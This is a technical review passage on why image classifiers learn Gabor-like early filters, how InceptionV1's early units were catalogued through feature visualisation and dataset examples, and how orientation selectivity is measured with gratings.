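The timing fits the idea that classifier training also selects for non-Gaussian directions, but can't establish that it does. Any localised edge filter produces sparse outputs on photographs, so kurtosis would rise as Gabor filters formed, whatever caused them to form.

Ricci and colleagues also calculated how much data such a search needs. With $d$ inputs and a single non-Gaussian direction hidden in synthetic noise, the FastICA algorithm needs on the order of $d^4$ samples, while no known efficient method needs fewer than about $d^2$. For AlexNet's 363-weight kernels, $d^2$ is about 130,000 and $d^4$ about 17 billion, ignoring constants. On real ImageNet patches, FastICA succeeded with a number of samples proportional to $d^2$, which they attribute to how strongly non-Gaussian photographs are. ImageNet's training images contain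 many more patches than FastICA needed.

### The argument from convolution

In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Hadji and Wildes (2020) argue in four steps that networks learn these filters because of their architecture, not because of the images.

1. Convolving a sinusoid with any kernel gives a sinusoid of the same frequency, as with the three-weight kernel and its gain. In complex notation, $e^{iu\cdot x}$ comes out as itself times a constant, which makes it an *eigenfunction* of convolution. Sinusoids are therefore a natural set of components for describing what a convolution does.
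2. A sinusoid extends over the whole image, while a network also needs to know where things are. Multiplying the sinusoid by a window $w(x)$ that falls off from its centre makes it local. Measuring how much of frequency $u_c$ is present around each point then amounts, up to a phase factor, to convolving the image with $w(x)\,e^{iu_c\cdot x}$.
3. The frequency response of this new kernel is the window's own response, moved from zero to $u_c$. The kernel passes frequencies near $u_c$ and suppresses the rest, so it is an oriented band-pass filter. With a Gaussian window it is a Gabor filter.
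4. Training improves a network's representation by making its filters span as much of the input as possible. Localised eigenfunctions can span any input, so training should arrive at them in every convolutional layer, whatever the images or the learning algorithm.

To test this, Hadji and Wildes used least squares to fit a Gabor-like function to every kernel in every layer of publicly available trained versions of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16. Most of the root-mean-square errors were below 0.1, and the bulk were below 0.01. In AlexNet, the median error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in later ones. For comparison, adding about 6% noise to an ideal filter gave an error of 0.04. The worst fits came from kernels that were flat or had no visible structure.

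These fits are weaker evidence than they look. Many of the kernels are 3×3, too small to determine a Gabor filter's wavelength. The fitting error also depends on the size of the weights, which Hadji and Wildes don't mention rescaling. Most importantly, they didn't fit kernels from untrained networks, so the fits can't show that training moved the kernels towards Gabor filters.

Step 4 is also open to doubt. Sinusoids are eigenfunctions of convolution with every kernel, so this fact doesn't explain why training would select Gabor filters. Spanning the input doesn't explain it either, because nine kernels that each have a single non-zero weight in a different position span all 3×3 grey patches, and nine random kernels almost always do too.

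AlexNet learned colour filters in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*. This is a counterexample to this argument, which implies that the same architecture should have learned oriented filters.

### Symmetry

Moving an object slightly in a photograph usually doesn't change its category. A network is *invariant* to a transformation, such as this shift, if transforming the input leaves the output the same. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, invariance forces a network's weights to be sinusoids, or their equivalents for symmetries other than shifts.

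The case of a single unit and a row of $d$ pixels that wraps around at the ends shows how this works. Let the unit have complex weights $w$ and an output that depends only on $|w\cdot x|$. If the output never changes when the row is shifted, then shifting the weights instead must also leave it unchanged. For the units that the theorem covers, two sets of weights of equal length that compute the same function can differ only by a factor of absolute value 1. So shifting the weights by one pixel must multiply all of them by the same factor $c$:

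$$w(n+1) = c\,w(n), \qquad c^d = 1, \qquad \text{hence } w(n) = w(0)\,e^{2\pi i k n/d}$$

for some whole number $k$. The weights form a sinusoid that completes $k$ cycles along the row. Its real and imaginary parts are two stripe patterns a quarter of a cycle apart, the same arrangement that makes a model complex cell indifferent to phase. On a two-dimensional grid that wraps around, the same reasoning gives stripes with a definite orientation.

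Marchetti and colleagues' theory derives orientation and frequency selectivity without any image statistics, but the stripes in the filters it predicts never fade out. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover localised filters such as Gabor filters, and that it requires complex weights, which classifiers rarely have. The theory also doesn't fit convolutional networks well, because their first layer doesn't need to be invariant by itself. A convolutional unit's output moves when the image moves, and the network becomes roughly invariant to position only through later pooling.

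### Localisation from sharp edges

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, used images with controlled statistics to test what causes localisation. They generated 28-by-28-pixel images of smooth Gaussian noise and passed each pixel through a function that flattens out at high and low values. Amplifying the noise beforehand pushes most pixels towards the two extremes and leaves sharp edges between patches. They trained a network with 100 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, to distinguish two classes of these images, one varying over shorter distances than the other.

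The network classified over 98% of the images correctly. About half of its units developed localised weights, and the other half developed oscillating patterns across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on Gaussian images with exactly the same correlations between pixels but no sharp edges. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but none of the units became localised. Because the correlations matched, the difference must come from the non-Gaussian structure of the first images.

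A simplified version with one unit shows where that structure enters. Leaving out the averaging over classes, its weights change during training according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \alpha\, C w + \beta\, \Delta T(w,w,w).$$

$C$ contains the correlations between pairs of pixels. $\Delta T$ contains the fourth-order statistics that remain after accounting for these correlations, and is zero for Gaussian images. Without the $\Delta T$ term, the weights never became localised, however sharp the edges were.

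Ingrosso and Goldt also trained a convolutional network on a one-dimensional version of the task, with kernels from 9 to 59 pixels wide. The learned filters had much the same shape at every width, and in the wider kernels the weights faded out well before the edges. This is evidence against the idea that kernel width determines localisation, at least in this task.

*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) explains how the weights of a single rectified unit become localised. When pixel values cluster near two extremes, groups of weights that are already large grow faster than the rest, until one group dominates. When most values lie near zero and a few lie far from it, large groups no longer grow faster, and the weights settle into waves or a flat line. The excess kurtosis of the individual pixels determines the outcome: the weights localise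 if it is sufficiently negative and don't if it is sufficiently positive. Simulations with 30 random starts for each setting matched this prediction.

This conflicts with ICA, which produced localised filters from data whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66. ICA only needs the data to be non-Gaussian, with kurtosis either above or below a Gaussian's. Lufkin and colleagues also constructed data for which a unit's sum has infinite kurtosis but the weights become a plain sinusoid, as their theory predicts. The rise in the kurtosis of the sums that Ricci and colleagues saw in AlexNet is therefore not enough to explain localisation. Changing the distribution of pixel values in real photographs without changing their spectra could show which account applies to image classifiers.

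Neither theory yet explains why the filters are oriented. Lufkin and colleagues report that their model develops neither orientation nor phase selectivity. They suggest that noise may be what is missing, because an earlier model of efficient coding linked noise to orientation.

### Random labels and the frequency band

Chowers and Weiss tested and rejected the theory that the first layer favours certain frequencies because they help to recognise objects. The reasoning behind the theory is that very fine patterns are often noise and very coarse ones often reflect lighting.

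They measured a layer's *energy profile*, which is its total sensitivity to each principal component $u_i$ of the training patches:

$$e_i^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k \cdot u_i)^2,$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_K$ are the kernels. Each component of natural patches corresponds closely to one band of frequencies. Trained networks were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, and for the network VGG11 the profiles from different random starts had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Chowers and Weiss then replaced the labels with random ones, so that there were no objects to recognise. The profiles hardly changed, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between networks trained on true and random labels. In another test they fixed the first-layer weights at their random starting values and trained only the later layers. Deep networks performed just as well on CIFAR-10.

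So the frequency band needs neither meaningful labels nor any benefit to accuracy. Chowers and Weiss explain it by how gradient descent works, using a network with one linear convolutional layer whose outputs are averaged over the image. If the labels are uncorrelated with the individual components, then after $t$ steps of size $\eta$, starting from very small weights,

$$e_i \propto \frac{\left|1 - (1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\right|}{\lambda_i},$$

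where $\lambda_i^2$ is the power of component $i$ in the training patches. Take three components with powers of 100, 1 and 0.01. Since power falls as one over frequency squared, their frequencies are in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100. With $\eta = 0.001$, the right-hand side has these values:

| Training steps | Coarse (power 100) | Intermediate (power 1) | Fine (power 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
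| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |

Gradient descent learns the strongest components first, so early sensitivity follows the spectrum of the images. Eventually sensitivity becomes proportional to $1/\lambda_i$, which whitens the images. Real training stops between these two stages, when sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies.

The formula matched the profiles of real, non-linear networks with correlations of about 0.9 on ImageNet and 0.94 on CIFAR-10, although Chowers and Weiss chose the value of $t$ that fitted best. In a stricter test, they amplified one component in every image patch, and the learned profile changed as the formula predicted. They also regrouped the CIFAR-10 images into ten classes by how much of a given component each contained. This broke the assumption about labels, and the correlation with the random-label profile fell to around zero.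 The task can therefore shape the first layer when the labels depend on simple patch statistics. This may be why AlexNet learned colour filters from clustered photographs, if the clusters partly reflected colour.

However, the energy profile does not determine the shapes of the filters. Mixing the kernels by a rotation leaves every $e_i$ unchanged, so full-width stripes, small round spots and Gabor filters can all have the same profile. The random-label experiment therefore explains the frequency band but not orientation or localisation. ICA addresses these two properties, since after whitening only the rotation remains to be found. The two accounts are compatible, since the spectrum could set the band while the non-Gaussian structure determines the individual filters. Ingrosso and Goldt saw learning proceed in this order, with pairwise correlations shaping the weights before higher-order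 structure did.

### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | Orientation | Frequency band | Localisation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding and ICA | Yes, from edges | Yes, from the images | Yes | Only if the patches are in colour |
| Eigenfunctions of convolution | Yes | Yes, but not which band | Assumed, through the window | No prediction |
| Invariance to shifts | Yes, in two dimensions | A single frequency per unit | No | No prediction |
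| Gradient descent on sharp-edged images | Not so far | Coarse or fine, depending on the class | Yes, for some units | No prediction |
| Gradient descent and the spectrum | No prediction | Yes, including its peak | No prediction | Sensitivity to each colour component |

Colour gets the least attention in these theories. Chowers and Weiss's formula includes it because a 3×3 colour patch has 27 components, some of which are differences between colours. The formula predicts equal sensitivity to a colour difference and a grey pattern with equal power, but it does not predict that one kernel will contain two complementary colours side by side.

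The theories' predictions would differ most for training on white noise, in which every pixel is independent. All frequency components of white noise have equal power, so the spectral formula predicts no preferred band, and if the noise is Gaussian, ICA yields no preferred direction. Hadji and Wildes still predict oriented band-pass filters, citing Linsker (1986), whose layered network developed oriented filters from random input. But Linsker's network used Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, and had no labels or error to reduce, so the result doesn't show what gradient descent would do in a classifier.

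Synthetic images with edges at chosen angles could test what determines the kernels' orientations in the same way. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) includes two training sets of overlapping squares, one with the squares aligned with the image borders and one with them rotated. If the edges in the images determine the orientations, a network trained on the aligned squares should learn mostly horizontal and vertical kernels, while one trained on the rotated squares should learn kernels at all angles. If convolution determines them, both networks should learn similar kernels.

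## A survey of InceptionV1's early units from the images that drive them

Displaying a unit's weights reveals little beyond the first layer, so researchers study later units by finding images that make them respond strongly. They construct such images by optimisation or search for them in a collection of photographs. In 2020 Olah and colleagues used both methods, together with the weights between layers, to sort all 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families.

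### Constructing an image by gradient ascent

*Feature visualisation* begins with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to raise one unit's activation, while the network's weights stay fixed. At each step the software calculates how much the activation $a$ would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then moves the whole image $x$ a small distance in the direction that raises $a$ fastest:

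$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}.$$

This is gradient ascent. It uses the same backward calculation as training, but changes the image instead of the weights.

For example, the kernel (−1, 0, 1) has an activation before rectification equal to the third pixel minus the first, so the gradient is (−1, 0, 1) for every image. Starting from noise of (0.2, −0.1, 0.1), 20 steps with $\eta = 0.1$ lead to (−1.8, −0.1, 2.1), which is close to a scaled copy of the kernel. The middle pixel keeps its original noise because it doesn't affect the unit. The other two would grow in magnitude without limit if the software didn't cap the contrast. With rectification, the ascent wouldn't start, because rectification turns the initial activation of −0.1 into zero, and small changes to the pixels leave it at zero. Software therefore often ignores the rectification for the first few steps.

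For a first-layer unit, the method only recovers the kernel. It is more useful in deeper layers, where the gradient depends on which earlier units are active and so changes from step to step. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) treats the result as causal evidence, on the grounds that any pixel that differs from the starting noise was changed because doing so increased the unit's response.

The argument applies fully only to the plain version of the method, which tends to produce unreadable pictures. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) visualised combinations of units in InceptionV1's first two layers. Their images resembled noise when they optimised the pixels directly, but were readable when they added two kinds of *regularisation*, meaning constraints that make the optimisation favour some images over others. First,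 they applied a small random transformation, such as a shift or rotation, at every step, so that only patterns that survive it could build up. Second, they described the image as a sum of sinusoids, scaled to have equal energy at all frequencies, and adjusted the sinusoids instead of the pixels.

These constraints can affect the property that matters most for a frequency-selective unit. Suppose the software shifts the image by −1, 0 or 1 pixel at random before each step. For a linear unit, the changes then add up to an average of three shifted copies of the kernel, in which stripes with a period of $p$ pixels keep a fraction

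$$\frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi/p)}{3}$$

of their strength. The fraction is 95% for a period of 16 pixels, 80% for 8, 33% for 4 and zero for 3. A unit tuned to fine stripes may therefore get a picture that is too coarse. The optimised image is good evidence that a pattern drives the unit, but weaker evidence about which spatial frequency drives it best.

The picture also depends on the objective. Optimising a unit at one position gives a single patch the size of its receptive field, while optimising the whole channel fills the image with copies of the pattern. *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, a gallery of whole-channel pictures, describes interesting textures in mixed3a and more complex but still local ones in mixed3b. The survey places curve and boundary detectors in these two layers. A curve repeated across an image looks like a texture, so the gallery's descriptions partly reflect this repetition.

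### One picture can hide an invariance

A single optimised image shows one stimulus that a unit responds to, but not which changes to that stimulus would leave the response the same. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) illustrates this with the simple and complex cells of the visual cortex. Gradient ascent produces a Gabor patch for either type of cell, so the image doesn't show that the complex cell would respond equally well to a patch with any other phase.

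In the sum-of-squares model of a complex cell, $a = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, one step of gradient ascent multiplies both $z_1$ and $z_2$ by $1 + 2\eta\|g\|^2$, provided that the two Gabor filters that produce them have equal length $\|g\|$ and are perpendicular as vectors. The ratio of $z_1$ to $z_2$, which determines the phase of the stripes, therefore never changes, and the finished picture has whatever phase was strongest in the starting noise. Repeating the optimisation from new noise gives a different phase each time for a complex cell, but the same phase for a simple cell.

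A *diversity term* makes this comparison systematic. The software optimises several images $x_1, \dots, x_m$ together and penalises them for being alike:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_m}\; \sum_i a(x_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the similarity of two images and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. If the images differ in phase but all have vertical stripes, the unit is insensitive to phase and selective for orientation. The penalty can also produce misleading images, because a large $\lambda$ favours differences between them even when those differences weaken the unit's response or come from irrelevant patterns. Researchers therefore need to check that every image in the set still activates the unit strongly.

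*High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses this method to argue that its units have no second preferred pattern. All the images optimised for one unit kept the contrast between fine and coarse texture. This makes it less likely that another pattern drives the unit equally strongly, but a pattern that drives it at half strength might never appear among such images.

### Searching photographs

*Dataset examples* are the photographs, or crops of photographs, that activate a unit most strongly. To find them, researchers run the network on a large collection of images, usually its training set, and record each unit's highest activation in each image, along with its position. They then rank the images by that activation and cut out the patch at the recorded position.

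The two kinds of image have different weaknesses. Photographs show what the unit responds to in practice, but many properties occur together in them. A patch of clear sky is blue, bright and smooth, so a unit that responds to any one of these could have skies among its top examples. Optimisation doesn't favour properties that don't affect the unit, but the resulting image may look like nothing the network ever receives. Olah and colleagues consider the two together already quite a strong argument about what a unit detects, with the photographs used to check for a second type of stimulus.

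How well photographs test what a unit detects depends on how many the researcher looks at. A mixed3b unit has 784 positions in each image, so ImageNet's 1.2 million training images provide more than 900 million patches. The ten that activate the unit most are roughly one in a hundred million. If a unit reaches an activation of 10 for curves and 6 for grids, its top ten patches will all be curves, even if grids are far more common and account for most of its activity. Olah and colleagues looked at moderately activating photographs for the curve detectors in mixed3b and found mostly imperfect curves and curves at slightly wrong angles. This is stronger evidence that the units detect curves than more examples of perfect curves would be, because a weaker second preference would show up at moderate activations.

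### The first three layers

According to *Curve Detectors*, researchers widely agree that Gabor filters form in first layers, but they disagree about whether later units track properties that people can describe. The survey begins with the Gabor filters and works towards the later units.

The survey divides the units in conv2d0 into Gabor filters, colour contrast units and an uncategorised remainder. Dey and colleagues report that 28 of the 64 units are Gabor filters. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article about the survey, puts Gabor and colour contrast units together at 85% of the layer, or about 54 or 55 units. This implies 26 colour contrast units and 10 uncategorised ones, or 27 and 9.

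The software library TF-Slim has a version of InceptionV1 that adds batch normalisation to nearly the same design. It is the best comparison for testing the guess that weak gradients left the original's first layer untidy. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found the TF-Slim version's first-layer kernels cleaner and thought batch normalisation was the likely reason. This comparison is fairer than one with a different network, although the two versions may also differ in other details of their training.

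Colour contrast units can differ in both hue and orientation, but different combinations of the two can describe the same unit. If a unit responds to blue on the left and yellow on the right, rotating its pattern by 180 degrees puts yellow on the left and blue on the right, and so does replacing each colour with its complement. A complete set with eight hues and eight orientations would therefore need 32 units, because half of the 64 combinations repeat the other half.

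Dey and colleagues divide the 64 units of conv2d1 into eight groups: low frequency, Gabor, colour contrast, complex Gabor, multicolour, colour, hatch and uncategorised. The Gabor-like units are less selective for a single orientation than those in conv2d0, the first layer, while the low-frequency units respond to coarser patterns. Some colour contrast units also tolerate more variation than their counterparts in conv2d0.

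Detectors for simple shapes first appear in conv2d2. About a quarter of its 192 units are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to the several short stripes of a Gabor patch. Other units detect tiny curves, corners or lines that spread apart, and one detects very tiny circles. Their optimised images show the shapes assembled from short Gabor-like segments. The units still respond moderately to incomplete shapes, so a line detector may respond to a small curve that follows part of its line.

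Texture and colour units make up much of the rest of conv2d2. Some respond to hatching (crossed sets of stripes), and others to generally fine or coarse texture. *Colour centre-surround* units respond to one colour in the middle of their receptive field and a contrasting colour around it. A handful respond most to different textures on each side of their receptive field, an early form of the contrast that high-low frequency detectors respond to in the next layer.

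### The two Inception modules

The variety of units increases sharply in mixed3a. Larger curve detectors appear, along with 15 high-low frequency detectors, brightness-gradient units (which respond to a gradual change from light to dark) and *fur precursors*. The fur precursors respond to fur-like texture and feed the more specific fur detectors in mixed3b.

Black-and-white detectors respond to the absence of colour. Nearly all their large weights are negative and come from colour units, so colour of any kind suppresses them. Up to this layer, colour contrast units mostly compare two complementary colours, whereas many later ones compare a colour with grey. Olah and colleagues suggest that detecting grey photographs could help the classifier if they are more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. This is a guess about why training produced the units, and their response to grey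 images doesn't test it.

Small-circle units in mixed3a combine early curves with the tiny circle detector, and some of them respond to eyes. Other units appear to detect triangles, judging by the images that drive them. However, later layers often use them as detectors for several edges at once, or combine them with many other units to find the outlines of convex objects. The driving images alone don't reveal these uses.

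The 480 units of mixed3b include some that hardly count as early vision, such as detectors for small, crude heads. Boundary detectors are the most notable new family. The images that drive them look like those for edge or curve detectors, so these units could be misclassified at a glance. They respond to several signs of a boundary between objects, including edges and changes in colour or texture. For most of these signs, the direction of the change has little effect on their response.

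Another group of units in mixed3b responds to shapes based on curves, including circles, spirals, S-shapes, *divots* (sharp curves that stick out) and *evolutes*, the survey's word for curves that face away from the middle. Oriented fur detectors respond where fur parts, like the parting in a person's hair, and probably exist because ImageNet has many dog categories. The layer still contains many simpler units, such as colour centre-surround and brightness-gradient units.

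Many mixed3b units fit no description well. Some seem to be a step toward detecting a particular part of an animal but still respond to many other things. The survey includes these hard-to-describe units under "other", but they may have nothing else in common.

The table gives the sizes of some of the groups.

| Layer | Group | Units | Share of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters | 28 | 44% |
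| conv2d0 | Colour contrast | 26 or 27 | 41–42% |
| conv2d0 | Other | 9 or 10 | 14–16% |
| conv2d2 | Lines | about 48 | about 25% |
| conv2d2 | Very tiny circle | 1 | 0.5% |
| mixed3a | High-low frequency | 15 | 6% |
| mixed3b | Curves | 10 | 2% |

### How the families were drawn

Olah and colleagues sorted the units by hand, considering each unit's optimised image, its dataset examples, and its connections from the previous layer and to the next. The work began as Chris Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time on every unit in the network. Attention varied greatly, and many units received only a few minutes.

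Olah and colleagues suspect that some of the families are "real", while others are categories of convenience or ones they have little confidence in. They defend sorting before having a theory to justify it by pointing to Mendeleev, whose periodic table came before any explanation of why the elements fall into groups. The comparison supports trying, but biology and chemistry have also produced plenty of classifications that later turned out to be arbitrary. They leave open whether their own classification is arbitrary too.

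A family is more clearly defined when its members are transformed copies of one another. Suppose ten curve detectors respond to the same curve at ten evenly spaced angles. Rotating the image by 36 degrees then moves the response from one unit to the next, which makes the family *equivariant* to rotation. If the pattern has rotational symmetry, the family has a smaller range of angles to cover. A curve looks the same again only after a rotation of 360 degrees, a line after 180, and a square hatch pattern after 90. Other families vary in hue or scale, although copies at different scales are usually in different layers.

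Researchers can test this definition's prediction by rotating images, as Olah and colleagues did for the curve detectors. A group such as "other textures" is harder to disprove because its definition implies no such prediction. Even some of the clearer families have what Olah and colleagues call "holes", where one of the expected copies is missing.

They also trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond the same way at any rotation. In mixed3b, it developed counterparts to InceptionV1's curve, boundary, divot and oriented fur detectors. This suggests that these families are not specific to one trained network. However, the network classified images very poorly, and people judged the resemblance by eye, as they had when originally sorting the units.

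Dey and colleagues tried to recover the differences within families automatically. They ran a million ImageNet images through InceptionV1, recorded the activations at one random position in each, and used independent component analysis to find 16 directions that describe how a layer's units vary together. Then they optimised images for points along each direction. In both conv2d0 and conv2d1, the images varied in the frequency, angle and phase of Gabor patterns and in four pairs of contrasting colours. The method also recovered all three Gabor properties from 28 artificial Gabor filters whose properties were known. Principal component analysis did not recover angle in the artificial filters, or Gabor frequency and green-red contrast in conv2d0.

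The agreement with the survey is not fully independent, because Dey and colleagues took their list of expected properties from the survey's families and then looked for them in the images. They warn that this invites confirmation bias. Their method also tests only whether units vary in these properties. It doesn't test the boundaries between families, which Olah and colleagues drew by judgement.

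### Automatic labels

Network Dissection replaces the human sorter with a set of labelled images. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, present it as a systematic way to identify the meaning of individual units. People first mark which pixels of the images belong to each of a list of concepts, such as skies, red things or striped textures. The software then finds where each unit is most active, typically keeping the top 0.5% of its activations over the whole collection, and compares those regions with the marked ones. The score is the *intersection over union*,

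$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A \cup L|},$$

where $A$ is the set of pixels where the unit is highly active and $L$ is the set of pixels marked with the concept. It is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. The unit gets the label of its best-scoring concept, provided the score reaches 0.04.

MIT CSAIL published the results for the first layer of a copy of AlexNet. Only 13 of the 96 units reach the threshold. Six are labelled with colours, six with textures ("veined" five times and "frilly" once), and one with "sky", with a score of 0.06. A first-layer kernel covers 11×11 pixels, too little of a photograph to recognise a sky, so the "sky" unit more likely responds to some local property that skies usually have, such as a smooth gradient or a particular colour.

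Most of the layer's oriented filters are among the 83 units below the threshold. The best labels for these 83 units include "chequered" (19 units), "striped" (13), "banded" (7) and "lined" (6), all with scores of 0.04 or lower. A unit can be selective and still score this low. For example, an ideal edge unit might respond only within striped regions and only to one of eight orientations. Within stripes of that orientation, it would be active on one pixel in five, at edges of a single polarity. If all eight orientations are equally common, the unit would cover 1/8 × 1/5 of the pixels marked "striped" and score 0.025. It would miss the threshold despite having no false alarms, because "striped" is a broader concept than what the unit detects.

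The method has a similar problem in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found many units in mixed3b whose dataset examples suggested that they detected curves, divots, boundaries or eyes, but which the method had weakly matched to something else, often an object too complex for such an early layer. Unit 372 of mixed3b matched "cat" best, though it appears to detect whiskers pointing left. The set of concepts has no entry for whiskers at a given angle, so the method can only choose the closest concept, and whiskers are usually on cats.

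Network Dissection has the advantage that anyone who runs it on the same network and images gets the same labels. The survey reports no check on whether its own sorting is repeatable, such as having two people classify the units separately and counting how often they agree.

### Testing whether the pictures help

A good picture of what a unit detects should help people predict its response to a new image. Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit in InceptionV1, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs and 82% when they were optimised images, compared with 50% for guessing.

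If participants either knew the answer or guessed at random, those figures mean that they knew it in 64% of cases with optimised images and 84% with photographs. Optimised images were therefore informative, but photographs helped more in this task. The task favours photographs because the new images were also photographs, so participants could match them by general appearance. For example, a participant who noticed that all the references showed grass could succeed without knowing whether the unit responded to green, fine texture or thin lines.

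Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task in which that kind of matching is less useful. They took a photograph that activated a unit, covered one of two square areas of it, and asked participants which covering changed the activation more. Without reference images, participants were right about 60% of the time, presumably because an important-looking object is often a good guess. Optimised images raised this to roughly two thirds, and photographs did about as well. Optimised images therefore gave people no clear advantage over photographs in predicting what an intervention would do, even if, as some argue, they are special because everything in them has a causal effect.

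Zimmermann's group later extended the two-photograph task to 767 units in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, so InceptionV1 is a favourable case for the survey. People were also less accurate when the photographs they judged came from less extreme parts of a unit's range. Those who have learned what a unit's strongest and weakest images look like are evidently less able to predict its responses to ordinary ones, which is a drawback of showing only top examples.

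These experiments report averages over units and over participants who spent a short time on each. They don't show that the survey's families are wrong, because Olah and colleagues also used the wiring and spent far longer on some units than any participant could. The results apply most directly to the many units they studied for a few minutes, where they relied more on the pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues (2023) went further in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, and altered networks so that the optimised images became misleading. The principle is that an image partway through optimisation doesn't look like a photograph, so a network can tell the two apart. Let $d(x)$ be 0 for photographs and 1 for noise and optimised images. A unit can then compute

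$$a(x) = (1 - d(x))\,f(x) + d(x)\,h(x),$$

where $f$ is its normal response and $h$ is any other function. On photographs the unit behaves as before, and the network's accuracy hardly changes. Gradient ascent starts in noise, where $d$ is 1, and so it produces an image that maximises $h$. By choosing $h$, Geirhos and colleagues could make the pictures show patterns that had nothing to do with what the unit did on photographs.

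Nobody suspects that InceptionV1 contains such a circuit by design, but Geirhos and colleagues found that optimised images and photographs often drive a unit in it through different earlier units. They also proved that optimised images can reliably describe only very restricted classes of function, which don't include neural networks in general.

This objection is weakest for the early layers. A first-layer unit's best stimulus follows directly from its weights. A conv2d1 unit has only one layer of units before it, so a researcher can check directly which of them an optimised image activates. By mixed3b, the routes could separate in any of four layers, and researchers need dataset examples to confirm that the pattern in the optimised image also drives the unit in photographs.

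## Measuring selectivity with controlled stimuli

The properties of a photograph tend to vary together, so photographs alone often can't show which property a unit responds to. Physiologists studying neurons avoid this problem by using artificial stimuli. They vary one property of an image, hold the others fixed, and record the response at each step. A plot of the response against that property is a *tuning curve*.

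The standard stimulus is a *grating*, a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. An experimenter can set its orientation, spatial frequency, phase and contrast separately. Networks are easier to test this way than animals, because a trained network responds the same way each time a stimulus is repeated and can be shown any number of stimuli.

### From a tuning curve to a number

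The most familiar summary of an orientation tuning curve is the *orientation selectivity index*:

$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{R_{\text{pref}} - R_{\text{orth}}}{R_{\text{pref}} + R_{\text{orth}}}.$$

The orientation selectivity index is $(R_{\text{pref}} - R_{\text{orth}})/(R_{\text{pref}} + R_{\text{orth}})$, where $R_{\text{pref}}$ is the response at the unit's preferred orientation and $R_{\text{orth}}$ is the response 90 degrees away. Responses of 0.9 and 0.1 give an index of 0.8. The index is 0 when the two responses are equal and 1 when the unit doesn't respond to the perpendicular grating. Some papers divide the difference by $R_{\text{pref}}$ alone, which gives 0.89 in the same example, so indices from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

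This index ignores every other orientation. The Sobel operator, for example, gets a perfect score of 1, because its output for perpendicular stripes is zero, although it keeps nearly two thirds of its response at 45 degrees. *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* (2014), a methods paper for physiologists, considers such traditional indices poorly suited to quantitative work. A common alternative uses the whole curve:

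$$\mathrm{OSI}_{\text{vec}} = \frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

The selectivity index represents each response $r_k$ as an arrow of length $r_k$ pointing at twice the grating's angle $\theta_k$. Because the angle is doubled, the arrows for gratings at 0 and 180 degrees, which are identical, point the same way, and the arrows for perpendicular gratings point in opposite directions. The index is the length of the arrows' vector sum divided by the sum of their lengths. *Circular variance* is one minus this index, so it is low for a selective unit.

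The two indices can disagree, as four invented units show. The last column gives the vector index after subtracting the smallest response from the whole curve, which some researchers do because activations can be negative.

| Unit | Responses at 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° | Two-angle index | Vector index | Vector index, minimum subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly tuned | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
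| Sharply tuned | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Two perpendicular preferences | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly flat | 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Only the vector index separates the broad unit from the sharp one. Both indices are zero for the unit with two perpendicular preferred orientations, and a hatch detector might respond to gratings in this way. *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through weight similarity* (Truong and Hasson, 2025) uses a measure that would detect this pattern. They rotated a wedge through 36 positions and split each unit's response into components that repeat one to five times per turn. A response with a single preferred orientation repeats twice per turn, while one with two perpendicular preferences repeats four times. They applied this measure to a late layer of small classifiers, but it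 would work equally well on an early one.

*Bandwidth* describes how sharp the peak of a tuning curve is. For orientation, a common measure is the half-width at half-height, the angle by which a grating can rotate away from the preferred orientation before the response halves. This is about 55 degrees for the Sobel operator and stripes with a period of 4 pixels. The half-width depends only on the curve near its peak, so it is not interchangeable with circular variance, which in monkey visual cortex is strongly affected by responses far from the preferred orientation.

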